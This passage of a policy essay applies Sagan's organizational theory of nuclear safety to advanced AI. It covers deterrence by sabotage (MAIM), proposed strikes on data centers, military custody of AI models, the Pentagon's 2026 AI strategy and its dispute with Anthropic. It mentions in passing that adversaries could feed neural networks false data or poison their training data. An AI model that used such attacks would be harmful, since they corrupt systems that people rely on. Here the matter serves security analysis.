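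In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja answered the proposal's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that the activity most worth deterring is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously and each generation designs the next. A country only months ahead might use one to gain an overwhelming lead. They also argue that sabotage is feasible, because the largest data centers are too big and hot to bury easily, security at most AI laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile.

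*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the original proposal's prediction from its recommendation. The prediction is that rivals will threaten or sabotage any attempt by a single state to build superintelligence, and the recommendation is that states should make this arrangement more stable. A reader could accept the prediction and still think the recommendation is dangerous.

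Sabotaging a project that might later give a rival the means to attack is preventive, but Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They blur the distinction between prevention and preemption by treating sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to other states' existence. The Truman administration's NSC-68 would not have permitted an attack on that ground.

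MAIM also reverses a principle of nuclear deterrence. Waltz and Sagan agreed that peace was more secure when each side's weapons could survive an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to stay vulnerable, and warn that heavily protecting one could look like a drastic escalation.

### What critics say, and the replies

Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND object that a state threatened with sabotage has little reason to stop. Giving up its project would leave it about as badly off as having the project destroyed, while continuing offers some hope of success. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that won't stop. Rivals would increase pressure in steps, and the state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. They also doubt that any government would continue regardless of the consequences once it expected such a response.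 The first part of this reply describes a plausible way to slow a project, but doesn't show that the threat would deter a state from pursuing one.

The RAND group also warned that poor intelligence about a rival's progress might lead a state to attack too early. Another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, worried that sudden advances could surprise governments. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both risks but attribute them to the race itself. They expect that without an agreed framework, states would improvise, and a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. MAIM's defenders want governments to discuss redlines, agree on a ladder of escalating measures and develop ways to inspect each other's data centers.

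Some disagreements are about how fast an intelligence recursion would happen. David Abecassis argues that it might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if the warning time proved too short.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney questioned whether a victim could tell who had sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the risk of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can trace it. That may be true of a single act of sabotage, but their escalation ladder uses early measures to signal a rival's growing alarm. A government can't understand that signal if it doesn't know who sent it or mistakes the damage for an ordinary fault.

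Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis also doubted that governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and military cyber commands need little encouragement, because their job already includes spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology. But Sagan's theory suggests that organizations with a standing mission to prepare attacks may carry on with it even when political leaders would want them to pause. A routine intrusion into a rival's data center could look like the next step on the escalation ladder, much as the Vandenberg test launch could have alarmed Moscow in 1962.

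### RAND's plan to ride out the transition

RAND researchers have also proposed a strategy that doesn't rely on stopping a rival. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that an all-out race is dangerous because each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whichever course the technology takes, rather than to win or slow the race, and it draws on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War.

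The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* takes a similar view and proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

Resilience would give both sides less to fear from coming second, and so less reason to attack. Sagan's evidence suggests that it might be hard to achieve, since a defense department could be as slow to pay for backup power or spare computing capacity as the American military services were to protect their nuclear forces. The problem has drawn at least some military interest. *Data Center Warfare*, an article from the Modern War Institute, a research center at the US Army's academy at West Point, argues that defense planners will have to consider how to protect large data centers from sabotage, cyberattack and conventional strikes.

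Iran has already shown that data centers are vulnerable to attack. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas*. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Iran was attacking what it regarded as part of an enemy's war effort, so the episode is weak evidence about whether a state at peace would bomb a data center to prevent AGI.

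### How likely is a preventive attack?

The most direct study of that question is by Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They set aside whether AGI is technically close and ask what would follow politically if progress continued. According to passages quoted in the newsletter Import AI, they identify four variables that affect the risk:

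- the kind of shift in the balance of power that leaders expect
- how well the available preventive strategies would work
- how much those strategies would cost
- how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is

In their account, a state is most likely to attack preventively when it expects a large shift in power that will leave it exposed to a hostile rival, and believes that force can prevent its decline without unacceptable losses. For AGI, the risk is highest if leaders expect explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and think that the change will be fast and that the first country to adopt AGI will keep its lead.

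Burdette and Demelash then examine three scenarios in which this pressure might lead to war. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps the estimate that war is unlikely but applies the comparison to preventive attacks in general.

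MAIM is concerned mostly with a state that is falling behind and sabotages the leader. Burdette and Demelash find more danger in the leader attacking states that are catching up, which is also closer to the American position in the late 1940s. Uncertainty about AGI may partly explain the difference. According to a RAND abstract, reposted as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, this uncertainty could increase the pressure for preventive action, but it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over an unclear danger. A state that already had AGI would know much better what it could lose.

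None of the four variables covers who advises the leader. Sagan's theory implies that the choice of advisers may affect how the leader assesses those variables, because military officers are more likely than civilians to think conflict inevitable and to expect an attack to work. Two governments in the same position could therefore reach different decisions, though this doesn't contradict the study's estimate.

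Import AI suggests that if belief in AGI's power raises the risk of attack, then teaching policymakers about that power could be dangerous, though keeping them ignorant seems hard to defend. American officials already hold many such beliefs. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the ideas that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly and would give its first owner lasting dominance became popular in policy circles under President Joe Biden. His administration responded by restricting China's access to advanced chips.

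### The CNAS report on intervening against China

In *Superpowers and AGI*, published on August 27, 2026, Stokes asks how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and doesn't predict whether it will arrive. He considers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it.

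In the summary, Stokes recommends that the government run a simulated crisis to explore whether Washington should act to keep China from reaching AGI, at what point and by what means. He also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI, opening diplomatic channels with China, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. RAND has run comparable exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which participants faced an AI crisis and diagnosed its implications in a meeting led by a simulated national security advisor.

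Press coverage focused on military strikes. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the body of the report on the options of a "laggard state", which include sabotaging the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The Chinese-language news site 华侨网 relayed a *South China Morning Post* story in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026). According to that story, the report also lists diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military options, including strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI system, possibly before China had achieved AGI.

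At an online event on September 3, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He was asking for planning, though the headlines made it sound closer to a call for war. Still, this planning would give military organizations a target list and conditions for using it.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Washington watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, said it would be extremely reckless to strike data centers over their possible future use, and warned that doing so could start a war between two nuclear powers. 华侨网 acknowledged that a think tank's report is not government policy, but argued that openly discussing such strikes poisons the atmosphere.

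Stokes argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn the technology into wealth, military power or influence, and might fail. If he is right, a government that bombed a data center to prevent Chinese dominance could start a war over an advantage China would never have gained.

### An illustrative calculation

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the biases Sagan describes could reverse a decision. Suppose a government is choosing between a strike and doing nothing. Let *q* be the chance of disaster if it does nothing, *L* the loss from that disaster, *s* the share of the risk that a strike would remove, and *C* the loss from the strike itself, including any retaliation. The strike looks worthwhile when *s* × *q* × *L* is greater than *C*. Two advisers agree that *L* is 100 but disagree about *q*, *s* and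 *C*.

| Estimate | First adviser | Second adviser | Sagan's reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster (*q*) | 0.2 | 0.6 | Officers tend to think war will come eventually |
| Share of risk removed (*s*) | 0.5 | 0.7 | Officers have more faith in the offensive |
| Cost of striking (*C*) | 30 | 15 | Officers give less weight to political costs and the aftermath |
| Expected benefit (*s* × *q* × *L*) | 10 | 42 | |

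The first adviser opposes the strike because she expects a benefit of 10 and a loss of 30. The second supports it because he expects a benefit of 42 and a loss of 15.

No single change is enough to persuade the first adviser. Raising *q* alone brings the benefit to 30, which only equals the cost. Raising *s* alone brings it to 14, and lowering *C* alone leaves a benefit of 10 against a cost of 15. Raising *s* and lowering *C* together gives a benefit of 14 against a cost of 15. With these numbers, nobody recommends a strike without also believing disaster is fairly likely. That belief is especially hard to check for AI, since no country has been through such a transition.

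RAND's rideout strategy would work mainly by reducing *L*. If resilience cut the loss from 100 to 35, even the second adviser would narrowly oppose a strike, because its expected benefit would be 14.7 and its cost 15. Covert sabotage lowers *C*. If a cyberattack removed only 0.3 of the risk but had a cost of 5, the first adviser would expect a benefit of 6 and approve it, even without any military bias. That adviser could be badly wrong if the victim retaliated and the real cost were much higher.

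### Do civilian proposals count against Sagan?

Civilians made the best-known of these proposals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang come from AI research and the technology industry. Stokes served on Biden's national security staff when Biden was vice president, according to *Jacob Stokes Bio* (2024) from the USCC, a congressional commission on China. These proposals show that civilians also think of preventive attack, and Sagan did not claim that only soldiers do.

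Sagan acknowledged that some civilians wanted preventive war against the Soviet Union, but found officers more persistent. He also argued that officers are more likely to get their way where civilian checks are weak. Neither claim is about who publishes proposals, and public writing is a poor guide to officers' opinions because serving officers have good reason to keep quiet, as Anderson's dismissal showed.

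The civilian proposals weaken one conclusion a reader might draw from Sagan, that keeping officers out of AI policy would keep preventive attack off the agenda. His point about narrow jobs may also apply to outside analysts, who don't have to govern after the strikes they discuss. Biden administration officials did have that responsibility and chose chip controls, but there is no evidence that they seriously considered an attack or that officers urged one.

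Exercises like those run by Predd and colleagues could provide a better test. Researchers could present the same AI crisis, with the same intelligence reports, to separate groups of officers and civilians. Sagan's theory predicts that the officers would recommend a strike more often. If they were consistently more reluctant, that would be evidence against the theory.

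## Advanced AI in military hands: custody, doctrine and safety

Sagan's theory also bears on who should hold the most capable AI systems. The United States had a similar debate about the atomic bomb, and for some years civilians kept the weapon while the air force kept the aircraft that would drop it.

### Who held the bomb

The army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress transferred the program from the army to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission took over in January 1947 and held the finished weapons as well as the factories. The armed forces planned and trained for atomic war without custody of the bomb, meaning physical and operational possession.

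In July 1948, a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to transfer custody of atomic bombs from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to the military. He and the services argued that the people who would have to use the bomb in an emergency should know it well and have it at hand. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, opposed the transfer, and Truman refused. Forrestal wrote in his diary that the president did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb.

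The Atomic Energy Commission's civilian custody of American nuclear weapons did not last. In April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman let the air force take nine nuclear cores. Eisenhower transferred many more weapons, and by 1967 the armed forces had custody of all finished weapons. Engineering contributed as much as policy. The commission could remove the core of an early bomb and lock it up separately, but in the late 1950s engineers began sealing the core inside the weapon. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that a unit holding a weapon could not set it off without a code.

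Sagan advises newer nuclear states to keep something like the older arrangement, with civilian organizations holding custody of the warheads and storing them apart from missiles and aircraft. An unauthorized launch would then need the help of two organizations, and while the warheads were being moved, somebody might discover that an alarm was false. In Perrow's terms, this loosens the coupling. It also makes the weapons less ready for use. A few central stores may be easier to destroy in a first strike, so the advice conflicts to some extent with Sagan's own concern for survivability.

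### Separation when the weapon is software

Unlike a bomb core, which can be in only one place, an AI model can be copied. It consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and a copy of them works as well as the original. Once a company installs a copy on a military network, keeping its own copy doesn't let the company control how the installed one is used. It would also be hard to prove that a user who returned a model had kept no duplicate.

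Civilian custody of AI would therefore have to mean control over something else the military needs. Sagan did not discuss this, but nuclear precedent suggests some possibilities. A civilian operator could keep the weights on its own computers and let the armed forces send requests over a connection. The operator could watch for misuse and cut off access, but commanders would lose the system whenever the connection failed, which is most likely in a war. Alternatively, the military could hold the model while another organization controlled the credentials it needs to operate weapons or enter other networks, which is closer to storing warheads away from missiles. Independent testers could also have the power to approve each new version before anyone used it, much as an electronic lock requires a code from outside the unit.

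Current American practice gives the supplier very little of this control. Defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts. Once the department had deployed the model, Anthropic had no access to it, could not directly see how the department used it, and could enforce its usage policy only as a contract. One safeguard scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores. The department had operational custody of a working copy of the model, while Anthropic kept the ability to train the next model.

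### Who holds advanced AI now

Private companies develop the most capable American AI systems, and the armed forces buy access to them. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, using records that The Intercept sued to obtain. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years.

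Others have proposed or predicted a state-run project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program to reach AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. It also recommended long-term contracts with leading AI and cloud companies, so it seems to have wanted the government to fund private laboratories more than to take them over. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

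The comparison with the Manhattan Project leaves open who would have custody of a state-run AI project. An army general ran the Manhattan Project, but Congress then decided that the army should not keep control of it. The AI project could go to the Pentagon or to a civilian agency such as the Department of Energy, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work and still builds American warheads.

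### The Pentagon's AI strategy

In the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (January 9, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" fighting force and described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He told senior leaders that "not moving fast enough" was riskier than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to reliably pursue what people intend, but Hegseth did not define the word and may have meant agreement among Pentagon offices.

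His orders were specific:

- The department should be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and this should be a primary criterion in choosing what to buy.
- Testing, evaluation and certification appear in a list of "blockers", along with contracting and hiring. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
- Officials must measure how fast they deploy AI and how much people use it. Usage and effect on the mission will largely decide which systems keep their funding.
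- Within 180 days, every contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

Legal safeguards remain in force under the strategy, and one of its projects calls for "rapid and secure" development of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The public text includes measures of speed, use, effect on the mission and model objectivity, but none of accidents or errors.

### The dispute with Anthropic

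The last of those orders was already causing a dispute with Anthropic. In the fall of 2025 the department told the company to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also thought existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

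At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The supply chain risk label is meant for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

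Anthropic sued in two courts under different statutes and got conflicting results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in Northern California, ruled largely in its favor. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, but noted that the department could choose any vendor it liked. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On September 25, a federal appeals panel in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

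Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought on November 20 that the court would probably agree, but it had not decided as December approached. The Defense Department had not waited for the courts. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on September 11 that the department had nearly finished moving those workloads and had begun deploying models tuned for military use.

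Both sides in the dispute were civilians, so it was not a case of civilians restraining soldiers. Hegseth and Trump hold the offices through which civilian control of the armed forces is supposed to work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the armed forces cannot be sure an essential system will be available if its supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The outsiders in Sagan's history, such as the RAND analysts and the Killian Committee, could only offer advice, which officials were free to reject. A company that can refuse a use is a stronger check than an adviser, although voters did not choose it. The software may still be unreliable even when an elected government has the right to decide how to use it.

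### Testing, secrecy and accidents

Applied to AI, Sagan's account of safety suggests that a military would neglect testing in favor of operational goals. Hegseth's orders fit this closely, because an office that pauses a deployment to investigate strange behavior will look slow by the measures he chose. The orders are evidence of the incentives these offices face, but they don't show whether accidents result.

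Secrecy could make failures harder to correct. Anthropic cannot see what happens on classified networks, so it would learn of a dangerous error there only if someone reported it, and operators who fear blame may not report it.

The most direct evidence on military software comes from Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), which departs from Sagan's framework. Ding objects that researchers who follow Perrow and Sagan look for the causes of accidents only after a system is in the field, when most of the decisions that matter for safety have already been made. In one study of military aviation mishaps that he cites, 70 to 90 percent of these decisions were made at the concept stage. The American military has usually bought software in a fixed sequence, from requirements through design and development to testing. Operators first try the product near the end, when changes are expensive.

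In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the software grew worse the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long. Ding blames the distance between the contractor, Raytheon, and the soldiers who used its product. He argues that the failure was not a normal accident, since people understood the fault and could fix it, and that a better safety culture in the army would not have prevented it.

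Ding then examines three accidents and one success. The USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Patriot batteries attacked friendly aircraft in 2003, and the USS *John McCain* collided with a tanker in 2017. The success was the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, in which an air force software unit called Kessel Run repeatedly revised its programs with help from users. Four cases are too few to show how often procurement causes accidents, but they do show that an inquiry limited to the crew and its commanders can miss the cause.

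The Patriot attacks of 2003 have more than one plausible explanation. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, emphasize automation bias, the tendency to surrender one's judgment to a machine that usually works. The operators had the final say over firing, but army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". Ding points to an earlier cause, the system's design. An engineering psychologist who tested an early Patriot interface thought it so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, but the army fielded the interface because it had already spent the money. The two explanations are compatible, and the second fits Sagan's expectation that organizations will protect past investments. Ding adds that the analysis should also include the contractor.

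Under the Pentagon's strategy, Hegseth wants software in users' hands early and feedback "within days not years", which is roughly what Ding recommends. This works only if complaints reach people who can change the product. Ding warns that passing on such feedback may cost too much when the military buys commercial software off the shelf. A general-purpose AI model is largely that kind of product, and secrecy makes feedback even harder to pass on.

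### Offensive uses and the protection of AI systems

Sagan's claim about doctrine suggests that officers would apply AI to offense before securing their own models, data and computing centers. The seven leading projects in Hegseth's strategy tend to fit this prediction. They include swarms, agents that assist with everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", and a program for "turning intel into weapons in hours not years". None of the seven is mainly about protecting the department's own AI from theft, sabotage or deception, though Hegseth also promised standards for secure data centers. This is weak evidence about officers, because a civilian signed the strategy, some of its projects are classified, and other Pentagon offices handle security.

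Military AI systems do need protection. Horowitz and colleagues noted in 2019 that an enemy could feed a neural network false data that it would misidentify with high confidence, or corrupt the data used to train it. An army that relied on such a system could be as vulnerable as the bombers at Strategic Air Command's overseas bases were.

An organization's fears can also influence an AI system through its data. During the Cold War the KGB built VRYAN, a computer program that compared Soviet and American strength. It was supposed to warn Soviet leaders when they would have to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Horowitz and colleagues call such a strike preemptive, but it would be preventive by the definitions used here. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched what their leaders already believed, and the program's assessments then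 reinforced those beliefs. The KGB was a security service, but armed forces could make the same mistake. If officers who expect war choose a system's inputs, its apparently neutral estimates may repeat their assumptions.

Corporate custody would not necessarily keep AI out of offensive operations. Even before the dispute, Anthropic's policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations.

### Reluctant officers and impatient civilians

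Sagan's history suggests that officers would resist AI that threatened their traditional roles rather than rush recklessly to adopt it. The navy's leaders were unenthusiastic about Polaris, and the air force neglected the ICBM. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who later worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that a culture attached to piloted aircraft slowed the development of combat drones. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green also cite a survey in which the troops who direct air strikes from the ground tended to prefer aircraft with a pilot on board, though other military personnel dispute that finding.

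Nuclear weapons give officers a further reason for caution. Sagan described an "always-never dilemma", in which a nuclear force must always be ready to fire on orders but never fire by accident or without authority. Horowitz and colleagues think a strong organizational preference for human control will probably limit the risks of automation in nuclear operations, but they find the safety record of those operations, including the incidents Sagan uncovered, less reassuring. They also thought it unlikely that risk-averse bureaucracies would lead in adopting AI, especially in nuclear operations. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy has made that expectation outdated for general military use.

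But the pressure for speed came from civilian leaders. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, thought the department had historically used too little AI. Hegseth once served in the National Guard, but he issued the strategy as a civilian official. A board for removing barriers makes sense only if the department's leaders expect resistance from below. When the Anthropic case reached the appeals court, a group of retired senior officers and former service secretaries filed a brief supporting the company. They volunteered to take part and don't represent anyone in active service, so their brief shows only that military opinion is not uniform.

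Sagan's theory can explain the resistance, but it has more trouble explaining the civilians' behavior. Outside pressure made nuclear forces safer in the 1950s, while pressure from the top weakened the status of testing in 2026. Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", which is close to the outlook Sagan attributed to officers. Slow certification limits how many untested systems reach the field, though it may look like bureaucratic inertia.

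Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, draws on both sides of the debate between Sagan and Waltz. He agrees with the organizational view that psychology and organizational behavior will affect nuclear risk more than the technology itself. People often overrate a new technology and stop looking for its errors, and later they may trust it too little. But he also expects that a government's willingness to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces will depend mainly on how secure it thinks its second-strike force is. This is consistent with Waltz's reasoning. Horowitz considers only systems built for particular tasks, not AGI, so his argument may not hold for a model that many offices use for many purposes.

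### Comparing the custodians

The main objection to using Sagan's theory against military custody is that the theory applies to every large organization. Companies and civilian agencies also follow routines, overlook information and fight over goals. Perrow developed the idea of normal accidents largely from civilian industry. Particular custodians therefore need to be compared with one another, and little research has done this for AI. The table applies the theory to each custodian.

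| | Armed forces | AI company | Civilian agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals that compete with safety | Readiness and advantage over an enemy | Revenue and a lead over competitors | Budget and the success of its own programs |
| Reasons to hide failures | Classification, careers | Trade secrets, reputation | Classification, political embarrassment |
| Main outside checks | Political leaders, Congress, courts | Regulators, courts, customers | Political leaders, Congress, courts |
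| Particular danger | Preference for the offensive | A competitor that accepts fewer limits | Promoting what it is meant to police |

Civilian agencies and contractors also have interests that can conflict with safety. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, a conflict that led Congress to abolish it in 1974 and divide its work. Ding finds that NASA's contracting process sometimes limited what astronauts could contribute on safety, and that its contractors pursued quick fixes to avoid late delivery. He also finds that large defense contractors use their political connections to keep the old development methods, because reform might cost them business.

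Companies have one advantage over the armed forces, since the people who built a model know how it fails. Amodei told the department that his proposed limits came from knowledge of the model, not from second-guessing military operations. But a company's caution protects the public only if its competitors are equally cautious or the customer has no other supplier. Hegseth had other vendors, and the department moved its work to them.

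Armed forces answer to elected leaders, and some of their units, such as aircraft carriers, have excellent safety records. But Sagan's evidence gives two reasons to worry about them more than about other custodians of advanced AI. They prefer the offensive, and their secrecy keeps critics out. A civilian agency would probably have a weaker preference for the offensive, but it might be just as secretive if its AI work were classified.

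The theory therefore gives more support to dividing custody than to choosing the best custodian. In 1947 one organization kept the bomb and another would have used it. A similar arrangement for AI would let the armed forces operate a model while a body that neither sold nor used it decided whether each version was fit for a given task. That body would need access to classified records of failures and the authority to delay a deployment. By contrast, the January strategy lets the Barrier Removal Board waive testing requirements unless Congress has written them into law.
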